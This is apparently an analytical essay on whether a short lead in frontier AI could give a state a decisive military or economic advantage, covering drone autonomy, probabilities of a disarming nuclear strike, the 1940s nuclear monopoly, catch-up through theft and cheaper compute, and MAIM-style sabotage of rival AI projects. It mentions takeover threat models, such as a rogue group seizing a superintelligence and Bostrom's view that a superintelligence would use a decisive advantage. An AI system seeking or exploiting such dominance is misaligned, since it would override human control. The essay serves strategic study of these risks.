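A narrow AI skill has made a large difference to drone strikes in Ukraine. Kateryna Bondar, of the Washington think tank CSIS, reported in 2025 that drones hit their targets 10 to 20% of the time under manual control and 70 to 80% of the time with autonomous guidance, which keeps working when jamming cuts off the pilot. For a 90% chance of at least one hit, an attacker needs 15 drones if each has a 15% chance of hitting, but only two if each has a 75% chance. A country without autonomous guidance could therefore compensate, but only by using seven or eight times as many drones.

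The Ukrainian systems that Bondar describes use small models trained on small datasets and run on cheap chips. A country six months behind in frontier models can build these too. It may lack battlefield footage and crews who know how to use the drones, and a better general model does not supply either quickly.

AI-supported targeting has also depended on practice. Emelia Probasco, of Georgetown University, found in 2024 that about 20 people using the American system Maven could match the targeting work of some 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The unit she studied had been training with the system since 2020. During this year's American campaign against Iran, the Air Force's special operations command turned to machine-learning tools that were already available, and its commander credited one with saving many aircraft (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*).

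The newest general models cannot be used in many weapons. According to The Cipher Brief, the Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so it can't build them into weapons, sensors or equipment that troops carry. An enemy would try to cut that connection early in a war. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the publication that once models are "good enough", the advantage shifts to operational data, fast deployment and integration with command systems.

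The political scientist Stephen Biddle has long argued that technology seldom decides battles by itself. In *Military Power* (2004), he explained that armies survive modern firepower by dispersing, using cover and coordinating different kinds of troops. He also studied the Gulf War of 1991, which Aschenbrenner compares to a future lead in AI. Biddle found that American technology was so devastating partly because Iraqi units made basic mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly. The same weapons would have achieved much less against a more skilful opponent.

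Biddle argued similarly in 2023 that new weapons had not revolutionised the war in Ukraine and that results still depended heavily on how each side used its forces. Most self-guiding drones arrived later, so his evidence is now somewhat dated. Pruet and colleagues think the war has shown that drones can undermine old assumptions about how well large weapons survive. Even if drones have changed the war more than Biddle expected, the change came from large numbers of cheap machines, which both Russia and Ukraine have, not from a lead in frontier models.

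Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay object on different grounds in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They regard AI as a way to make predictions easily, which is useful only with good data and human judgement about what to aim for. Good data is scarce in war because conditions change and the enemy tries to deceive. People on the same side may also disagree about their goals. Easier prediction therefore makes data and judgement more valuable, and opponents will attack both.

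DASH 3 fits this argument well, since the winning tool had the best-prepared data. But Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before today's general models, and the tools in DASH 3 could turn a commander's written intentions into plans, one of the tasks that used to require an officer's judgement. If models take over more of that work, model quality will matter more than it did in 2025.

For now, a deficit of months in general-purpose models would barely affect drones or dogfighting aircraft, which run on specialised systems. It could matter more for staff with access to a data centre who analyse intelligence or draft plans, but they would probably lose only some speed and accuracy. Only forces without such tools risk irrelevance, and a follower six months behind has them.

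### Destroying 300 targets at once

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of military dominance. In "subnuclear dominance", a state uses new weapons to subdue its rivals while nuclear deterrence survives. In a "strategic monopoly", even nuclear-armed rivals lose the ability to strike back. A strategic monopoly would come much closer to a decisive strategic advantage, and a simple calculation shows that its outcome threshold is very high.

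Suppose a country has 300 launchers and an attacker destroys each with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is p³⁰⁰.

| Success per target | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | 1 in 5 million |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

Raising the success rate per target from 99% to 99.9% turns almost certain failure into probable success, though the gain would look trivial on most tests. To go from a 10% to a 90% chance of destroying everything, the attacker has to raise that rate from 99.24% to 99.96%, which is less than one percentage point but cuts failures by a factor of 22. On CAISI's scale, such a reduction would take about nine months, as it would for any long task with a single try. However, submarine detection will not improve as fast as scores on a coding benchmark, because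 it needs new sensors as well as better software.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to advanced AI, has a formula for when an attack would pay:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

V* is the smallest prize that would justify the attack, π is the chance of complete success, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of the attack itself. If I is negligible, an attacker with a 5% chance of success needs a prize worth 19 times the damage it would suffer from retaliation. At 74%, a prize worth about a third of that damage is enough. Few leaders would calculate like this with their own cities at stake, but the formula shows how quickly the incentive to attack grows as the chance of success rises.

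Setting a single threshold for a successful disarming nuclear strike treats every failure as equally bad, which is disputed. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that most academics hold something like this view, because even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would devastate the United States. But American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, destroying each extra launcher has some value, so success is a matter of degree.

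The assumption that targets are independent matters even more. Suppose the attacker still succeeds against 99% of targets on average, but all its failures come from one shared flaw, such as sensors that are all fooled by the same decoy. It would then destroy every target 99% of the time and none 1% of the time, so correlated failures can make complete success more likely than the table suggests. But a 10% chance that the whole system has a hidden flaw of this kind would cap the chance of complete success at 90%, however accurate the system otherwise is.

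Testing would not remove this doubt. To be 95% confident of a 99.9% success rate, an attacker would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani stress that nobody can rehearse such a strike against the real targets. Testing malware on a rival's nuclear command network, for example, could look like the start of an attack.

### Hidden submarines, decoys and early launch

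Submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. In the example, a missile defence that stopped 90% of the warheads surviving a first strike would raise the attacker's chance of complete success from 5% to 74%, provided each launcher held one warhead. The same defence would let through 20 warheads from a single surviving submarine that carried 200.

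Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025), in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, accept that AI could improve the tracking of submarines and mobile launchers by combining data from many sensors. But they expect the side being tracked to respond, often cheaply. It can cover roads with netting, build decoys, jam sensors or drive its launchers faster. Decoys can help even if they are not very convincing. If an attacker that destroys 99.9% of the launchers it identifies also dismisses one real launcher in a thousand as a decoy, its chance of destroying every launcher falls from 74% to 55%.

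Their confidence has some historical support. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times very good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. This lead in detection lasted far longer than a few months but never allowed a disarming strike.

A country can also launch its missiles on warning, before the attacker's arrive and hit its silos. Land-based missiles take just under 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, so the attacker would have to blind the warning system too, or strike from closer range. Cutting off the leadership may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister, and the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to retaliate if its leaders were dead.

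Pimpale (2026) makes the best opposing case in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He thinks a disarming strike has been physically possible but too expensive, and that AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead could then afford radar satellites that spot the wakes of moving submarines, lasers that detect them at depths of up to 200 metres, underwater drones that follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space. A rival with weaker AI would pay more for each new missile than the leader would pay to counter it.

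Pimpale's figures do not quite support this reversal. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. A tenfold saving would make the two equally expensive, but he assumes the interceptor's cost falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. Even a tenfold saving would be hard to achieve. Research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending at the two rocket companies he examines, so if AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production and components, where he also expects AI to replace much of the office work.

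Small drones could threaten part of an arsenal sooner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that autonomous weapons could attack nuclear forces and their command posts very quickly. In June 2025, Ukraine used 117 drones, smuggled into Russia on lorries, to hit bombers at several air bases. But parked bombers are far easier to find than submarines, and Ukraine said the operation took more than 18 months to prepare.

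Fear of a disarming strike may do harm well before such a strike is possible. A state that doubts its deterrent might let junior officers launch missiles, or it might automate retaliation, which *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes as a way to ensure a response even if the command system is attacked. Horowitz expects states to integrate AI more dangerously the less they trust their ability to strike back. So a lead of months could make a nuclear accident more likely even if it never made a first strike feasible.

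At today's pace, a lead of months in general models would not plausibly give a country the ability to carry out a disarming strike. It would mostly need hardware in orbit or under the sea, which takes years to build in view of its rivals. The most likely exception is software that finds mobile launchers in satellite data the country already collects, though this would still leave the rival's submarines. Winter-Levy points out that a rival might not notice such an improvement and so would have no reason to respond.

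A large acceleration of science would change this. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030, which would produce a century of progress by 2040. Even a lead of months would then equal years of research at the current pace. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that it might be impossible to adapt systems such as submarines fast enough, since America's first Columbia-class submarine takes 11 years to build. The follower would have to rely on decoys, extra launchers and launch on warning, which it could put in place sooner.

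## Whether a lead can be used before it closes

A leader gains something lasting from a sharp threshold only if the lag is longer than the time the leader needs to turn the capability into a result, and the result still matters after the follower catches up. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale calls the time needed the "breakout time" and asks whether a rogue employee who controlled a superintelligence for only a few hours could use it to dominate the world, or a military coup that held it for a few days. The answer depends partly on materials, since a cyberweapon needs only a computer while a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium.

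The usable window is the lag minus this preparation time. The table shows this window for a lag of seven months, using invented preparation times.

| Action | Leader's preparation time | Usable window | Leader's head start in results if the follower prepares 20% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operation | 6 weeks | 5.6 months | 6.7 months |
| Planning software for military staff | 5 months | 2 months | 6 months |
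| New weapon in service | 5 years | None | None (the follower is 5 months ahead) |

The last column is included because the follower also needs time to prepare. If both countries take five years to put a weapon into service, the leader still gets it seven months earlier, although by then the follower has had the underlying capability for more than four years. If the follower takes only four years, it gets the weapon first. For slow projects, a seven-month lead in models therefore matters less than a modest difference in how fast each country builds.

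The leader also has to guess how long its lead is. A security executive told The Cipher Brief that China runs models it has not released, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. A leader that expects a seven-month lead and spends five months preparing to use it will be too late if the lead is actually four months.

### The American lead in nuclear weapons

In the past technology races Bostrom examined, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next, according to Katja Grace's summary. The Soviet Union, for instance, launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States followed less than four months later. The American monopoly on atomic weapons lasted 49 months, from the first American test in July 1945 to the first Soviet one in August 1949. Both arsenals grew slowly at first, according to declassified American figures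 and later estimates of the Soviet stockpile.

| End of year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 |

The United States did try to gain something from its nuclear monopoly. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all nuclear technology. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the communist countries were a minority in the United Nations. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested a nuclear ultimatum to bring about a world government, but the United States never issued one. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States sent bombers to Britain, the same type that had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan. The blockade lasted about ten more months, and an airlift did more than the bombers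 to end it.

The monopoly achieved so little partly because the United States had few bombs. In May 1949, a panel of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 of them on 70 Soviet cities. They expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but they did not think it would force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing quickly into Western Europe. The American stockpile only reached 133 in 1949, the year the monopoly ended. So although the Soviet Union was more than four years behind, the United States could have carried out an attack on that scale for at most a few months before the monopoly ended.

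The United States kept its advantage after the first Soviet test. At the end of 1950, it had about 60 times as many bombs as the Soviet Union, but it did not attack. Readers in Grace's discussion group disagreed about whether an attack would have worked. One thought that the United States could have dominated the world by striking early and replacing its bombs quickly. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. A third argued that a government would probably decline a gamble with even odds of hegemony or destruction. Bostrom thought a superintelligence with a decisive advantage would be more likely than a human group to use it.

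The American lead in thermonuclear weapons, which get much of their energy from fusion, was shorter. The United States set off a 10-megaton device in November 1952, but it was far too big to use as a weapon. Nine months later the Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that used some fusion. The United States had no hydrogen bombs ready for use until early 1954, when the first few entered the stockpile. If the 1953 Soviet test counts as catching up, the United States had no usable window. If catching up required a more powerful two-stage bomb, which the Soviet Union first tested in November 1955, the window was a little under two years.

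Even a two-year lead gave little advantage, because both countries already had ordinary atomic bombs. If the Soviet Union had been first, the United States could still have retaliated with more than a thousand atomic bombs, and by then it had tested one with a yield of 500 kilotons. A new capability gives its owner less of an advantage when the follower's older weapons can already do terrible damage.

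In 1945 the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons, whereas a country that leads China in AI today faces hundreds of them. China's current lag in AI is also about a seventh as long as the American atomic monopoly. But AI could be much quicker to use. Each early bomb needed plutonium or enriched uranium that took months to produce, while the owner of a new model can run as many copies as its chips allow on the day training finishes. If the leader can get the result it wants with software alone, AI could give it a longer usable window than the bomb did, despite the shorter lag.

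### How followers catch up

Spies helped the Soviet Union build its bomb. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a LessWrong post about a history of the hydrogen bomb, describes an American officer who inspected cargo bound for Moscow during the war and found copies of secret reports and a map marked with the name of Oak Ridge, one of the Manhattan Project's main sites. But Kokotajlo (2019) points out in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union needed four more years. It knew a good deal about the design, but it had to build the reactors and factories itself.

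A stolen AI model is a finished product. If it has a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, it takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. The thief still needs enough chips to run it and may have to adapt the code to different hardware. This could take weeks or months, but far less than four years. A theft copies all the progress that went into the model at once, so a leader could lose its whole lead in a day. As the leader trained better models, the follower would fall behind again unless it learned enough from the stolen one to keep up.

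Kokotajlo argued that theft might not keep pace with faster research. If AI sped up progress 10 to 100 times, spies would still take about as long to recruit, and people would leak secrets at roughly the old rate, so the leader could accumulate more unshared ideas between leaks. He acknowledged that Britain had tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, because entrepreneurs and spies smuggled out blueprints and expertise, but he thought a single AI project would leak less than a whole economy. His argument works better for ideas, which leak a few at a time, than for a finished model.

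Followers can also catch up legally. An open-weight model gives them the result of another company's training for free, and that company cannot take it back. Distillation gives them less, but it requires only access to answers from the leader's model. A follower that copies nothing can still wait for training to become cheaper.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains that better chips and algorithms reduce the cost of training a model to a given level. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. As costs fall, more developers can afford a given capability (the *access effect*), and each developer gets a better model for the same money (the *performance effect*). The biggest investors therefore reach each new capability first and have moved on by the time others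 reach it.

Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms alone make a given result about three times cheaper each year. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Together, these trends make a given result about 4.2 times cheaper each year. If everyone has the same algorithms and spending stays constant, a developer that spends half as much as the leader reaches each capability roughly six months later. The delay is roughly 13 months for a developer that spends a fifth as much, and 19 months for one that spends a tenth as much.

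The lag gets longer if the leader keeps its methods secret. If the developer with half the leader's budget also learns of each new algorithm six months late, it trails by about ten months instead of six. But the lag gets shorter if training costs fall faster. If both developers have the same algorithms and costs fall twice as fast, the one with half the budget trails by about three months. This is another reason to doubt that a leader's lead would stay the same number of months if AI research accelerated.

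Pilz and colleagues also describe when the follower's delay matters more or less than usual. If performance on a task has a ceiling, as it does for reading handwritten digits, the leader soon has little room to improve and others catch up. In a zero-sum contest such as trading, a slightly better model might win a disproportionate share of the profits. An early leader may also gain customers and economies of scale that it keeps after rivals match its model.

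### How slowly armies and economies adopt AI

A state also loses part of its lead while its institutions learn to use the technology. Pruet and colleagues interviewed national security leaders, many of whom considered adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, compared an armed force that can't absorb AI to someone sitting in front of a feast with their jaw wired shut. Another expert thought officials had enough information about AI but did not really believe in it, so more briefings would not help.

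The obstacles to using a lead before it closes are mostly practical. Aaron Estes told The Cipher Brief that most battlefield AI projects get stuck between a prototype and a system that soldiers trust. To get further, an armed force needs clean data, secure computers, clear rules about who may authorise what, and connections to older systems not designed for AI. The Pentagon adopted a strategy to speed this up in January 2026, but according to The Cipher Brief, its budget did not reflect the strategy.

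A government can also lose access to a leading model for political reasons. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified American networks, and it signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic later refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk. In principle, a dispute like this could set the United States back by more months than it is ahead of China.

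The wider economy has a similar problem. The United States makes the best models, but Stanford's AI Index ranked it 24th in the world for adoption, at 28%, according to The Cipher Brief. Singapore reached 61% and the United Arab Emirates 54%. A country can therefore lead in making models but trail in using them. These figures are weak evidence about economic benefit, because they count users and not what those users achieve.

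These delays vary in length. A small intelligence unit that already has secure computers could use a new model within days, while an army that has to retrain its officers might need years. Pruet and colleagues propose that analysts measure one part of the delay, "compute mobilization latency", which is the time between a government's decision to use a country's computing power for a national purpose and that power becoming available. A country with fewer chips could be ahead in a crisis if it could redirect them faster.

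### When a temporary lead becomes permanent

Slow adoption would matter less if a lead grew by itself. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models how this could happen. A *decisive economic advantage* is a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time. It is weaker than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage because it concerns a gap in resources and does not imply that the richer side can or will coerce the other.

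The model tracks the gaps between a leading country and a follower in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and their hardware. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human workers in every task. Wider use gives a country experience that improves its AI, and better AI encourages wider use. A richer country can also buy more chips. The follower copies the leader's ideas and adopts its practices, which narrows the gaps.

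In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts quickly. If x is the gap in quality and z the gap in use, then after any initial advantages have faded,

dx/dt = −ax + βz

dz/dt = ρx − bz.

Here a and b are the rates at which the two gaps would close by themselves, β measures how much wider use improves quality, and ρ measures how much better quality increases use. When a and b are positive, the lead becomes self-reinforcing if

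βρ > ab.

Suppose each gap would close at a rate of 20% a year by itself. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the lead eventually halves about every seven years. If both are 0.3, it doubles about every seven years. Whether the lead fades or grows without limit does not depend on its initial size.

If better AI directly speeds up the development of still better AI, *a* can be negative, and the lead then always grows. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion, but in his model a leader can also become dominant without one. A shortage of chips initially holds the leader back. If it spends enough of its extra income on chips, it can overcome the shortage while the poorer follower remains short of them. Slow investment delays this but does not necessarily prevent it.

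Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In about half of them, the leader became at least 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years, and in about a fifth, the two converged. The length of the head start mattered less than one might expect. With a three-month head start, 42% of runs ended in a 100-fold gap, and with a two-year head start, 60% did.

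The 50% figure depends heavily on the parameter ranges and is not a forecast. Sytsma drew the parameter for self-improving AI evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five-eighths of the runs had an intelligence explosion built in. Of those roughly 2,500 runs, 1,942 reached a 100-fold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, only 82 did (about one in 18), and more than half converged. The result therefore depends mostly on whether AI research accelerates itself, and the model gives little reason to expect economic feedback alone to make a seven-month lead permanent.

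The equations also assume that catching up gets no easier as the gap widens, though in reality a follower that is far behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that if catching up did get easier, a lead that grows without limit in his model would instead level off, perhaps at a very large size. The model leaves out alliances and any loss of control over AI.

Even with an intelligence explosion, the leader took about ten years on average to become 100 times richer, so the follower would have time to react. Sytsma tested what happens if the follower responds once the leader is five times richer. The more effective response restricted the leader's computing power and supply chains and slowed its research. At medium strength, it prevented a 100-fold gap in 68% of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6% of those with one. Limiting how widely other countries used the leader's AI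 did much less in both cases. China would find the more effective response difficult because the United States and its allies control most of the supply of advanced chips. If China expected an intelligence explosion, it would have a strong reason to act before the leader's advantage became obvious.

### Preventive attack and sabotage

In Pruet and colleagues' example of two nations, the follower has more reason to attack the leader's AI programme if AI's benefits arrive abruptly than if they arrive gradually. The leader could accept an agreement that keeps the two roughly equal, but in both cases it wants to keep its lead because AI is valuable for other reasons. The follower therefore can't assume that the leader will stop.

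A simple inequality makes the follower's choice clearer. Let p be the chance that the leader will gain a decisive advantage and use it, D the damage this would do to the follower, s the chance that an attack would prevent it, and C the cost of attacking, including retaliation. Attacking is better than doing nothing if

p × s × D > C.

Suppose D is 100 and an attack has an even chance of success. If the attack starts a war in which the follower loses 30, it is worthwhile only if p is above 60%. If the follower can secretly sabotage the leader's programme and lose only 5, sabotage is worthwhile if p is above 10%. When the follower would lose so little, sabotage is tempting even if it thinks the leader will probably never dominate it.

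The inequality leaves out the option to wait and decide later. If progress is gradual, a follower can wait another few months, learn more about p, and still attack if it has to, but if progress is abrupt, it may have no later chance. Two followers with the same estimate of p could therefore act differently, one waiting and the other attacking at once, because they expect progress to be gradual or abrupt. Since followers act on these beliefs, one might attack to prevent a jump in capability that would never have happened.

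Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is especially plausible if the leader can't credibly promise not to use AI to dominate its rivals. Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. They don't see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If they are right, inspections that let each side check on the other could remove much of the reason to race or attack. Gradual progress might also help. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord, a philosopher, says he thinks increasingly capable systems would make the danger visible to political leaders, who would then want to protect their families and countries.

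In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose keeping the peace through the threat of sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then physically attack data centres if those failed. Each state would know this and so would not try. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the situation between the great powers. To make it more stable, they want states to agree in advance on which responses to expect, build data centres away from cities, and allow some inspection.

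The proposal takes advantage of short leads. A follower seven months behind can keep the leader from dominating it by delaying the leader's programme by seven months, without having to destroy it. But the leader can retaliate in kind, which restores its lead and sets both countries back seven months. The prospect of retaliation could discourage a first act of sabotage, which would help to keep the peace but would also weaken the threat that is supposed to restrain the leader.

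MAIM also requires the follower to know what the leader is doing. Otherwise, the follower might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not a better algorithm running inside it, and Pruet and colleagues warn that advances made in a small data centre might be essentially impossible for an adversary to observe. It is also hard to say which advance should trigger an attack, because if capability rises smoothly, there is no obvious point at which ordinary research becomes a bid for dominance. Even with access to Anthropic's own data, METR could not measure the company's research speed precisely.

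Sabotage may not work for long either. A company can keep copies of its model in several places and move training to another site. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq moved its weapons programme into secret facilities and expanded it. A leader could also use its best models to protect its networks, so cyberattacks might become less effective when the follower most wanted to use them. The follower would then have to choose between accepting the leader's advantage and bombing the territory of a nuclear power.
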